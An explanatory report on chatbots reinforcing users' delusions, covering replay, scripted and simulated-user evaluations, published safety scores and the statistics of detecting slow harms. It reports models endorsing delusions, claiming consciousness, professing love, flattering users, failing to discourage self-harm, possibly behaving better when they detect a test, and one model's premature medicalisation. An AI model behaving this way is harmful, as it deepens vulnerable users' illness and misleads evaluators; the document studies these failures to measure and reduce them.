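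The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest overall. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Once a conversation had gone wrong, the chatbot tended to stay consistent with what it had already written. Sycophancy may therefore be only part of the problem, and a chatbot also needs to be able to recover after a bad reply. Mehta and colleagues propose testing this by replaying real delusional conversations, and *DelusionEval* (2026) measures related behaviour.

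The method relies on order in time, but one thing can come before another without causing it. Something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless night, could lead a user to write more about a delusion and draw matching replies from the chatbot. People confirmed only about two-thirds of the user messages that the language model marked as delusional, and readers can't tell from a message how firmly its writer believes it. The influences the team measured also fade within a few turns, so the study has little bearing on what builds up over weeks.

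### Did chatbots cause these delusions?

The strongest reason for doubt is how people entered the sample. All 19 logs came from people who reported harm, or from their families, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no sign of delusions. They had no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily without coming to harm, and GPT-4o may have praised those people just as often. The researchers can therefore use the logs to describe a spiral, but not to determine which features distinguish it from an ordinary long conversation.

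Some of the users may also have been ill already. In 15 of the 19 logs, the language model flagged at least five messages in which users reported a mental disorder. This is suggestive at most, because the code also covers past conditions, self-diagnoses and conditions such as ADHD, and people confirmed only six of the ten flags they checked. Drugs can also be a cause. Torres was taking ketamine, and *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, attributes a patient's psychosis to a substance, although a chatbot supported the patient's beliefs.

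Technology has long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 description of patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients have had delusions about radio and television. On this view, someone who would once have believed that the television was sending them special messages now believes this about ChatGPT.

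Unlike a television, a chatbot replies to the particular idea a person has just expressed and adds details to it. The closest precedent is therefore *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person comes to share another's delusion. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophantic advice also support one part of the loop, because they show that agreement can increase certainty in people who were not selected for being ill. Their participants were members of the public with ordinary disagreements, so the experiments can't show that agreement produces delusions. Chandra and colleagues showed that this mechanism could produce extreme confidence without any illness, though only in a simulation.

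The evidence that chatbots sustain and strengthen delusions is better than the evidence that they start them. Au Yeung and colleagues consider it an open question whether a chatbot can trigger psychosis in someone with no history of mental illness. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. If they are right, it is a mistake to ask whether the illness or the chatbot was responsible, because either one might not have been enough alone.

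Strengthening a delusion may matter as much for safety as starting one. Mehta and colleagues point out that mildly delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. Whether they become a clinical problem depends on how firmly people believe them, how much they think about them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot could turn a person's existing, harmless odd idea into an illness by making it more convincing and absorbing.

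It is less clear what the chatbot should write instead. Mehta and colleagues note that flatly contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, so an affirming reply is not necessarily worse for the user than a blunt denial. They could not test the alternatives experimentally because provoking long delusional episodes in volunteers would be unethical. However, the rival explanations make different predictions about a less sycophantic model. If chatbots only supply the subject matter of delusions, the number and severity of delusions among the model's users should stay about the same. If chatbots strengthen delusions, there should be fewer severe cases.

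## Can weeks of use be simulated before launch?

Researchers cannot ethically lead volunteers into a delusion to see how a new chatbot responds, but they can test the chatbot on the kind of conversation in which delusions have developed. A language model's only record of a conversation is the text the software sends it before each reply. If a tester sends a conversation that somebody else had over a month, the model treats the earlier replies as its own and answers the latest message within seconds.

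The context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how much history a tester can supply. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, note that the original ChatGPT could process about 3,000 words, while some recent models can take in hundreds of times as much. Testers build a long conversation in one of three ways:

- History replay starts from a finished conversation, either real or invented. The tester cuts it off after one of the user's messages, sends everything up to that point to the new model, and scores the reply.
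- Scripted escalation uses a fixed list of user messages that become steadily more worrying. The tester sends the first message, keeps the model's reply in the conversation, sends the second message, and carries on to the end of the list whatever the model writes.
- A simulated user is a second language model with instructions to behave like a particular kind of person. The two models write to each other for a set number of turns, and the tester scores the exchange.

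These methods differ in how much the tested model can influence the conversation. In a replay, its reply changes nothing that follows. In a script, its replies stay in the conversation, but the user's next message is fixed. Only a simulated user can respond to what the model wrote, but testers then have to rely on a second model to imitate a person.

### Replaying the conversations of harmed users

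*DelusionEval* is a history-replay test built from the chat logs of 18 of the harmed users whom Moore and colleagues studied. It works as follows:

1. The researchers divided the logs into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 behaviours, they chose up to 50 stretches in which the original chatbot clearly showed that behaviour. This produced 589 different histories and 12,591 messages.
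2. For each user message in a history, the model under test received the original conversation up to that message and wrote a reply.
3. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the reply showed the behaviour. The researchers counted the behaviour as present if the rating reached a set cutoff.
4. They discarded the reply, put the original chatbot's reply back in its place, and moved on to the next user message.

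The behaviours fall into five groups: sycophancy, delusion, relationship (such as professing love for the user), facilitating harm and discouraging harm. A high score is good only for discouraging harm. Testing one model cost between $34 and $228, so a developer could afford to run the test before every launch.

| Source of the replies | Delusion | Relationship | Discouraging harm |
|---|---|---|---|
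| Original chatbots in the logs | 86% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 11% | 63% |

The first row exaggerates how much later models have improved, since the researchers chose these stretches because the original chatbots replied badly in them. GPT-4o had written about 64 per cent of those bad replies, yet it scored much better when it answered the same messages again. The researchers suggest that the gap also arises because the replay leaves out system prompts and memory features that may have affected the original chatbots. The replay may therefore understate how often such replies occur in real use.

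Comparing retested models is fairer and shows clear but uneven progress. Delusion-linked replies fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o to 15.6 per cent with GPT-5.4, but GPT-4o had done worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models were not reliably better. Delusion-linked replies were lower with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, at 11.2 per cent, and among Anthropic's models, relationship behaviour was 13.6 per cent in Haiku 4.5 and 27.0 per cent in the larger Opus 4.7. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason before replying made no statistically clear difference.

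The group averages combine behaviours that differ greatly in seriousness. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in only 1.2 per cent of the replies tested for that behaviour, but wrote about metaphysical themes in 41 per cent of those tested for such themes. The sycophancy group includes praise, and the judge flagged a reply that congratulated a user on 30 days without alcohol or drugs. A model could lower its sycophancy score by becoming colder, which would not always be an improvement.

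The judge also makes mistakes. In an earlier check, GPT-5.1 matched the majority view of human annotators on about 80 per cent of examples. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is accurate enough to distinguish GPT-4o from GPT-5.4, but less convincing for the gap of about four points between GPT-5.4 and its mini version, because the judge might misclassify replies in one model's style more often than in the other's.

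### Does a longer history make the replies worse?

A model adapts its replies to patterns in the text it receives, so the longer a conversation has gone in one direction, the more examples the model has of going along with it. *DelusionEval* tested the effect of length by running GPT-5.4 on stretches of conversation with and without earlier messages from the same conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of its replies without the earlier messages and in 41.1 per cent with 350 of them.

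The researchers also adjusted for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the behaviour being measured. Each extra 100 messages still raised delusion-linked replies by about 4 percentage points and relationship replies by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. They detected no effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm. Conversation length therefore seems to weaken some safeguards even after accounting for the bad examples in a long history.

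The self-harm result comes from only one model and 40 stretches of conversation involving six people. The two percentages also come from partly different conversations, because not all of them were long enough to supply 350 earlier messages.

Nicholls and colleagues had more control over the history because they created it. One of the researchers spent 116 turns chatting with an earlier ChatGPT model as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee to document evidence for his belief. In each test, the team gave one of five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by one of 16 messages from Lee. In some of these messages, he proposed to stop his psychiatric medication or to cut off his family.

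Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risk, such as accepting the delusion, and for safety, such as expressing concern or suggesting outside help. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all 116 turns. It denied being conscious when it had no history, but called itself an emergent mind when it had the full history. Gemini 3 Pro also became significantly riskier with more history. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 for risk with no history, so even a one-message test would have revealed the problem.

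Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the conversation history grew. They often took responsibility for the earlier replies, which another model had written, and used the established relationship to encourage Lee to get help. A short test would therefore have underestimated the danger of GPT-4o and missed some of the strengths of the safer models.

These results are hard to reconcile with *DelusionEval*, in which the later GPT-5.4 did worse with longer histories. The difference may come from the models, but the histories also differ. Lee's story moves steadily towards illness and gives a model more warning signs at each stage, whereas a real log can wander for hundreds of messages. A long history contains both evidence that the user is unwell and examples of the chatbot playing along, and models may weigh these differently. Nicholls and colleagues used only one invented conversation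 and generally collected one reply per test, so their result could also depend on the details of Lee's story.

### Messages that get worse on a schedule

Scripted tests can compress the development of a delusion into a short conversation. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early example, uses 12-turn scripts in which the user first voices delusional ideas in turns 4 to 6, and these become fixed in turns 7 to 9. For Eugene Torres, the change took weeks.

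*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) uses a slower script of 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The scripted user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He begins with mildly strange experiences and ends with psychotic ideas that involve the AI. The team sent the same messages to 15 models, and four psychology students judged when each model began to treat the situation as a possible mental-health problem.

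| Models | First day of clinical framing | Advice to step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 3 to 6 | On 23 to 28 of the 30 days |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking | 7 and 14 | Never |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four older Claude models | 21 to 26 | On none to 9 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never |

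Four of the 15 models had identified the problem after ten messages, and 11 had after 30. But the user's messages become more plainly psychotic as the script goes on, so these counts don't show whether the seven that identified it later needed a longer conversation or a more obvious case.

An early alarm isn't always a good sign. Sterna and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response as premature medicalisation, because by day 3 the user had reported little out of the ordinary. Every model was tested with the same deteriorating user, so we can't tell how often the models would have raised the same alarm with someone who was merely tired and worried.

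Because the script is fixed, the user writes the same message on day 20 whether, on day 5, the chatbot told him to see a doctor or confirmed his suspicions. A fixed script makes models easy to compare, but it removes the feedback loop that may make long conversations dangerous. The test can measure when a model detects a problem, but not whether that would have helped the user.

### A second model playing the user

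Simulated users restore the feedback loop between user and chatbot. In Spiral-Bench, a test by the software developer Sam Paech, the model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker". The tested model has 30 conversations of 20 turns each with this character, some about conspiracy theories and others about wild ideas, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. When the test came out in 2025, the article reported safety scores ranging from 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 to more than 86 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3.

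In *AI Psychosis* (2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues based their simulated users on real Reddit users. They found 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality, and matched them with similar users who did not post about mental health. GPT-5-nano read five posts by each person and imitated their style in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and two small open models. A classifier rated each turn from 0 to 1 for language associated with delusions.

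With GPT-5, the rating rose by an average of 0.021 per turn for simulated users based on the first group and fell by an average of 0.013 for those based on the second. The other two chatbots produced almost the same pattern. This alone does not show that the chatbots caused the rise, because a model imitating someone preoccupied with unreality might drift further in that direction with any partner. The researchers acknowledge that two models can reinforce each other in ways that no human user would. They also trained the classifier on posts from the same forums, so the rating may partly reflect the topic of conversation.

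In another part of the experiment, the chatbot received the user's current rating before each reply. Its replies became more cautious, and the rating now fell, by 0.019 per turn with GPT-5. The simulated users were otherwise the same, so the chatbot's replies clearly affected the result. It is much less certain that the same replies would calm a real person, who has a life outside the conversation and reasons for holding the belief.

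Mitchell and colleagues identify further problems with simulating users over long periods. Most simulators cover only a few sessions. As they run for longer, the possible course of a person's life becomes more complicated and the simulated person becomes less realistic. Telling a simulator to play someone of a particular age or background can produce stereotypes. Simulators also can't reveal kinds of harm that are absent from their training data, which is a serious weakness when the purpose is to find harms nobody has seen yet.

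Simulated users are more useful for comparing two chatbots, or the same chatbot with and without a safeguard, than for predicting how many people a chatbot will harm.

### What developers test before release

OpenAI and Anthropic now use versions of these methods. In 2025, OpenAI said it needed to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with the help of more than 170 mental-health experts cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI then added tests of emotional reliance and mental health to its standard pre-launch review, starting with GPT-5.1.

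Some pre-launch tests replay past conversations. In its GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI describes its offline evaluations as typically "very long conversations" that contain undesired replies from earlier models. It also tests voice models on invented prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-Live-1 model scored higher for safety on these prompts than its older voice mode, with 0.91 versus 0.72 for emotional reliance, 0.84 versus 0.57 for mental health, and 0.98 versus 0.72 for self-harm. OpenAI chose the prompts to be difficult and cautions that the scores do not show how safe the model is across all conversations.

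OpenAI's emotional-reliance test checks whether replies break the company's policy on unhealthy attachment, but it does not measure attachment itself. The moderately warm chatbot that produced the most attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues would probably pass.

Tests on single messages can miss differences between models that appear in longer conversations. In results Anthropic published in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 per cent of single messages that clearly indicated a risk of suicide or self-harm, and its successor Opus 4.5 to 98.6 per cent. In conversations with several turns, Opus 4.1 scored 56 per cent and Opus 4.5 scored 86 per cent. When the models took over real conversations that earlier versions had begun, they scored 36 and 91 per cent.

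Anthropic's more recent system cards mostly report stable results. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 performed much like its earlier models on user wellbeing and judged Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8. The exception was the June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which reported worse responses in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt in its own chatbot app. Other companies that build products on the same model write their own system prompts, so their users would not automatically benefit.

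The coverage of these tests is also uneven. In one system card, Anthropic groups its mental-health evaluations under two headings, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating, with none for emotional dependence. Its automated audits do measure sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions, on which its 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1.

Testers also need to use the same version of a chatbot as the public. Outside researchers usually reach a model through its API, the connection that software developers use, rather than the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 20-turn conversations and found large differences between the API and the chat app. When they retested the same API connection two months later, the model's behaviour had completely reversed. A test result may therefore be out of date before a slow harm has had time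 to develop.

### What can testers compress?

Testers can compress the part of a long relationship that consists of text, but not the changes in the person.

| What weeks of use involve | What a tester can reproduce before launch |
|---|---|
| A very long conversation | All of it, in seconds |
| The chatbot's earlier mistakes | The text, though another model usually made the mistakes |
| Details remembered from previous conversations | Some of it, if the test includes the chatbot's memory feature |
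| Days or weeks between conversations | Dates in the text, which models often interpret badly |
| Lost sleep and isolation | The user's description of them, but not their effects |
| Growing attachment | Messages that express it, but not the feeling |
| Changing goals | Changes that someone has already recorded or invented |

Models can also have trouble accounting for elapsed time. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, ten mentions of distress may be more worrying over ten weeks than in one session. The model receives about the same amount of text either way. The researchers cite studies in which models failed to track elapsed time even when the text contained exact times. Developers could test this before launch by giving a model the same ten messages twice, once dated a few minutes apart and once dated a week apart, and checking whether its replies differ as they should.

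Simulating ten weeks of chatbot use would not show how those weeks change a person. Someone may start using a chatbot for work, turn to it for advice after an argument, and stop calling the friend they argued with. Mitchell and colleagues point out that tests usually hold the user's goal and personality fixed, but both can change over months. A replayed log may contain such changes, but only those of the person who wrote it, responding to the chatbot they used at the time.

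Kirk and colleagues showed that people can grow sadder at the end of conversations while the chatbot's appeal fades. These methods could not have shown that. The researchers questioned the same people repeatedly, with ordinary days in between. A simulated user could fill in the same questionnaire, but its answers would come from the model's training data and instructions, since nothing has happened to it between sessions.

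### What a failure or a pass shows

If a model fails a replay test, it has written a harmful reply to a message that a real user sent, or that a tester thought a user might send. That is enough reason to investigate and may be enough to delay the launch, but it does not show how often users would receive such a reply. *DelusionEval* acknowledges that a history written by another chatbot may put the tested model in a situation it would never have reached by itself. For example, a model that would have questioned a delusion at the third message may have to answer the twentieth after a history in which the other chatbot agreed with the delusion throughout.

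OpenAI's simulations and its online experiments gave different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be partly because the difficult conversations in the simulations would be rare in an experiment with ordinary users, so both results could be correct.

A pass shows that the model handled a particular set of known dangers under test conditions. *DelusionEval* warns against taking a good score as evidence that a model is clinically safe. Its histories come from 18 people, and most of the original conversations were with GPT-4o, so a new model that harms people in a different way could pass. The test also scores each reply separately and then discards it, so it cannot detect a model whose small mistakes build on one another.

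The model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. To protect users' privacy, *DelusionEval* replaced real names with invented ones, some with professional titles that could look odd in a casual conversation.

Developers can learn more from either result by running the model already in use on the same histories. If the new model does clearly worse, they have a reason to hold it back even without knowing how many users would reach such a conversation. If it does better, they know it improves on the old model in these conversations, but not how either model affects people after a month of use.

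## How many users and how many weeks does it take to detect a slow harm?

To learn how a model affects people after a month of use, a company has to let people use it for a month. It must first decide how many people to follow and for how long. Both numbers depend on how rare the harm is and how soon it appears, and the number of people also depends on how often the same harm occurs without the model.

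### When a test finds no cases

If 1,000 people use a new model for several months and none of them develops a delusion, the model could still be dangerous. A group of that size would contain no cases about 90 per cent of the time if the true rate were 1 in 10,000.

Suppose a test of n users finds no cases of harm, and let p be the probability that the model harms any one user. The probability that all n users escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians treat a rate as implausible if it would produce no cases less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which they call the rule of three. They can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

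If a company finds no cases of a harm among 1,000 users, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm's rate is about 3 in 1,000. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the company would have to find no cases among about 30,000 users. On a platform with a billion users, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100,000 people harmed.

The rule assumes that testers recognise every case. If they notice only half, they need 60,000 users to support the same claim. It also assumes that the people in the test run the same risk as the public. A company that knew who was most at risk could test fewer people. Suppose the harm falls entirely on the heaviest 1 per cent of users and affects 1 in 100 of them, which is again 1 in 10,000 overall. Finding no cases among 300 heavy users would then be as informative as finding none among 30,000 users chosen at random. The research by OpenAI and MIT found the most signs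 of dependence among the heaviest users, but people prone to delusions may be harder to identify in advance.

All 30,000 people must also use the model for longer than the harm's time to onset.

### When the harm also happens without the chatbot

Some people become psychotic without ever using a chatbot, so a large test will contain cases even if the model is harmless. Testers therefore need a comparison group to judge whether the new model's users have more cases than chance would explain.

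Take 0.07 per cent as the rate with the old model, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose a new model raises this by a fifth, to 0.084 per cent. The number of users needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate, 0.0007, and p₂ is the new one, 0.00084. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent chance that the test will wrongly report a difference when the two models are equally safe. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80 per cent power). The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the test has to detect.

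Detecting the difference between the two models would take about 616,000 users per group. Groups that large would have about 431 cases with the old model and 517 with the new one. Chance typically shifts the gap between two such groups by about 31 cases, so it would be unlikely to produce a gap of 86. A trial of 1,000 people split into two equal groups could not distinguish the models, because the expected numbers of cases would be only 0.35 and 0.42.

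| Rise over a rate of 0.07% | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 million |
| 20% | 616,000 |
| 50% | 112,000 |
| Doubling | 34,000 |

Halving the rise to be detected nearly quadruples the number of users needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. A platform with a billion users could fill two groups of 616,000 by enrolling about one user in 800. University researchers who recruit and pay their participants could not enroll nearly that many.

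False alarms increase the number of users needed. If half of the recorded cases were false alarms that occurred equally often with either model, a 20 per cent rise in real cases would raise the recorded number by only 10 per cent. Each group would then need about 2.4 million users.

Detecting a change in an average takes far fewer people. If researchers score everyone on a questionnaire, each group needs about 16/d² people, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The shift towards asking a sycophantic AI for advice was 0.19 standard deviations, which takes about 435 people per group to detect. So trials with one or two thousand participants can detect a change in attachment or advice-seeking but provide almost no evidence about psychosis.

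### Adding users does not add weeks

The calculations so far assume that everyone who will be harmed is harmed before the test ends. A shorter test misses some cases, and how many it misses depends on how the cases are spread over time.

One simple assumption is an exponential curve, in which the same fraction of the remaining cases appears each week. If half of all eventual cases appear within eight weeks, half of the remainder appear in the next eight, and the share that has appeared after t weeks is 1 − 2^(−t/8). The eight-week figure is invented because published trials and chat logs don't provide a reliable one. The table compares this curve with a fixed delay, in which every case appears in the sixth week.

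| Weeks of use | Cases seen, exponential onset | Cases seen, fixed delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | None |
| 4 | 29% | None |
| 8 | 50% | All |
| 12 | 65% | All |
| 26 | 89% | All |

With exponential onset, a company can make up for a short test by enrolling more people. In two weeks, 30,000 users with no cases would rule out only an eventual rate above about 1 in 1,600, because most of the cases would still be to come. Ruling out the original rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 189,000 users with no cases in that time. With the fixed delay, a two-week test would find no cases however many users it enrolled.

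A two-week test cannot show which of the two curves is right, because a safe model and one whose harm begins in the sixth week would both produce no cases by the end of the second. Adding users makes the results for those two weeks more precise, but only a longer test can show what happens later. A total such as "60,000 user-weeks" doesn't show how long people were followed, since 30,000 people followed for two weeks produce the same total as 1,000 followed for 60 weeks.

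Users also don't all start on the first day. If they join steadily during a four-week stage, the average person has used the model for only two weeks when the stage ends. With the exponential curve above, about 15 per cent of eventual cases would then appear during the stage, instead of 29 per cent. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) notes that the people with the most days of use in a test are probably the most loyal users. Testers who look only at these users can mistake a difference between kinds of people for a change over time.

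*Evaluating for the long term*, which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, gives a typical range of three days to three months for commercial experiments, depending on the service. A three-day test would capture less than 4 per cent of the cases on the eight-week curve.

### Why a short test can mislead about direction

A short A/B test can also give a wrong idea of the effects it detects. Sadeghi and colleagues at Microsoft describe two common patterns. A novelty effect is an initial burst of interest that fades as people get used to a change. The appeal of warm chatbots faded in this way over four weeks. In a primacy effect, people use a feature more as they learn how it fits into their habits.

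Their example comes from Microsoft's news home page, where a test replaced a button for the Outlook website with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 per cent and clicks on the whole page by 4.7 per cent, which would normally count as a success. But the increase shrank rapidly each day. The researchers believe that people kept clicking because they expected the old website, and they stopped the test early to avoid annoying users. In another Microsoft test, a bug showed people a blank page, and page views shot up as they tried to reload it.

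In these cases, clicks were a poor guide from the first day. In others, the measured effect later reversed. *Evaluating for the long term* describes a YouTube test that lowered the ranking of videos classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5 per cent lower than in the comparison group after three weeks but higher after three months. Facebook saw the opposite pattern when its ranking system stopped penalising clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years.

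Such reversals appear to be rare. Most of the workshop's participants did not consider them a common problem, and thought published work exaggerates them because they are interesting. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a significant result had become significant in the opposite direction. But teams usually stop experiments early if the effects are very large, good or bad, so the experiments that run for months are a selected group. The participants agreed that systematic evidence remains scarce.

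When reversals occur, they tend to involve the quality of content, or attempts to make more money at the expense of keeping customers. An update that makes a chatbot less candid to win users' approval resembles a drop in quality, so a company has more reason to expect a reversal from it than from a new button.

It would not be reassuring either if the short-term and long-term results agreed, because most of these experiments measured use or revenue, and use can rise as people become dependent. Harm to users needs to be measured separately, in both the short and the long term.

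### Holdout groups and the Google method

A company can learn about later effects directly by keeping a randomly chosen holdout group of users on the old version for a long time and comparing them with the users who get the new one.

Facebook has one of the longest-running holdout groups, 0.5 per cent of all users, who have seen almost no adverts since 2013 (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*). Facebook assigns people to it at random when they sign up, so their earlier experience cannot affect the comparison. In 2022 the researchers, several of them employees of Facebook's owner Meta, surveyed 53,166 people from inside and outside the group. They offered users money to give up Facebook for a month and carried out some of the offers. The median amount wanted was $31.95 among people who saw almost no adverts and $31.04 among those who saw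 them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

However, people who saw adverts spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook, so measuring time spent would have given a different impression of the adverts' effect. A company could likewise keep a holdout group for its chatbot and ask both groups the same questions about friends, sleep and reliance every few months.

A holdout can be large enough even when it is a small share of users. If everyone else serves as the comparison, the holdout in the psychosis example needs about 280,000 people to detect a 20 per cent rise. For a company with a billion users, that is well under 0.5 per cent. A company with ten million users that held back 0.5 per cent would have only 50,000 people, enough to detect a rise of roughly 50 per cent.

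Holdouts work only if the two groups remain comparable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighted their survey to represent people who had used Facebook in the past month. If adverts had driven the people who most disliked them off Facebook, the survey would have missed them. A chatbot survey could similarly miss users who had quit after a crisis, so a company would have to contact everyone it originally assigned to either group, including those who had left.

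The versions also need to stay distinct. *Evaluating for the long term* notes that companies often keep updating the new version during a long test. After six months, the difference between the groups reflects a series of updates, and nobody can tell which one caused it. Keeping people on the old version also leaves them worse off if the new one turns out to be safer.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a method that Google's advertising team developed to separate the effect of using a product for a long time from the effect of using it today. The team was studying whether people who see many poor adverts learn to ignore adverts in general. A long A/B test measures this learning badly, because seasons and other changes to the system can shift the immediate difference between versions by more than the learning itself.

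To solve this, the team ran the test for about three months and then gave both groups the same version. Any difference that remained must have come from what the groups had experienced before. To follow the change as it happened, they also gave the new version each day to a new random set of people who had otherwise seen the old one, and could compare them with people who had seen the new version for weeks.

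Because of the results, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50 per cent over two years. A chatbot company could copy the design by giving everyone the same model after three months and checking whether the group that had used the warmer one still had more trouble managing without it. This would detect only effects that outlast the switch, so it might catch a delusion but miss a bad habit that disappeared along with the model that encouraged it. Losing a familiar chatbot might also cause distress, which would look like lasting harm in the test. The method takes as long as any other three-month experiment, and its main result comes only at the end.

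### Predicting later harm from early signs

Companies would prefer not to wait. A surrogate is an early outcome that stands in for a later one, as the size of a tumour stands in for survival in some cancer trials. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early outcomes into a single prediction by using two sets of data:

1. In older data, researchers look at people for whom they have both the early outcomes and the later one, and estimate how well each early outcome predicts the later one.
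2. In a new experiment, they measure how much the treatment changes each early outcome.
3. They multiply each change by its predictive weight from the older data and add up the results.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that past chatbot users' dependence scores after six months were 0.3 points higher for each extra point of distress at ending conversations in the second week, and 2 points higher for each hour less per week they spent with friends. If a new model raised early distress by 4 points and cut time with friends by half an hour a week, the index would predict a rise in dependence of 0.3 × 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.2 points. The company would have this estimate after two weeks.

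Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California whose effects over nine years were already known. They set aside the later outcomes for one of four sites and predicted them from the first six quarters, using the other sites to learn the weights. The prediction came close to the real long-term effect on employment, and its standard errors were 35 per cent smaller than if they had waited for the later outcomes.

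The method requires the new experiment to assign people fairly, which randomisation ensures. Surrogacy is a more demanding assumption. It means that the treatment affects the later outcome only through the early ones. If a chatbot harmed some people by encouraging them to stop their medication, and the company measured only distress and time with friends, the index would miss this. The link between early and later outcomes must also be the same in the old data and the new experiment. It might differ if only one of the two models has memory, because its users might become dependent in a different way.

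Continued use of the chatbot breaks the surrogacy assumption almost by definition, because measurements from the second week cannot include the effects of what the chatbot writes in the tenth. Unlike a course of job training, which ends, a permanent change to a chatbot keeps affecting people, and *Evaluating for the long term* lists this among the unsolved problems.

Weights estimated from old data can also be wrong. People with few friends may both feel more distress when conversations end and become more dependent later, without the distress causing the dependence. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of hidden influence makes the index overestimate long-term effects. It also describes the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases early engagement but reduces the number of people who stay.

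Companies have still found the approach useful. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested it at Netflix, using 14 days of data to predict results at 63 days. The predicted and actual results led to the same conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. But of the changes that the 63-day data showed to be worth launching, the index identified only 79 per cent in one calculation and 65 per cent in another. High overall agreement is easy to achieve if most changes make no clear difference, and for safety the important changes are the few that do.

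Netflix could check its predictions because it had run the longer experiments. Chatbot companies would also have to run longer experiments to check an index for harm before relying on it. Participants in the platform workshop thought an index works best on changes similar to those it was built from. Gathering this evidence can be slow. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) used Google's long studies to predict later behaviour from short-term measures, but each study supplied only one data point and usually took about three months.

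### How many patients drug regulators ask for

Drug regulators face the same problem with medicines that people take for years. In the 1990s, authorities in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on how many patients companies should follow before approval. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets out the standard for drugs meant to be taken for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. The agency's website lists it as current.

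| Requirement | Usual number of patients | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Any length of treatment | About 1,500 in total | Measure common side effects, such as those affecting about 1% of patients within three months |
| Six months at the intended dose | 300 to 600 | See how side effects change over time and detect delayed ones affecting roughly 0.5% to 5% |
| At least a year | 100 | Detect serious effects that appear or worsen late |

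The last figure follows from the rule of three. If none of 100 patients has a serious side effect in a year, the true rate is probably no higher than 3 per cent, which is the guideline's reason for accepting so small a group. The guideline also says the choice rests largely on judgement and practicality, because information on how side effects relate to length of treatment was incomplete.

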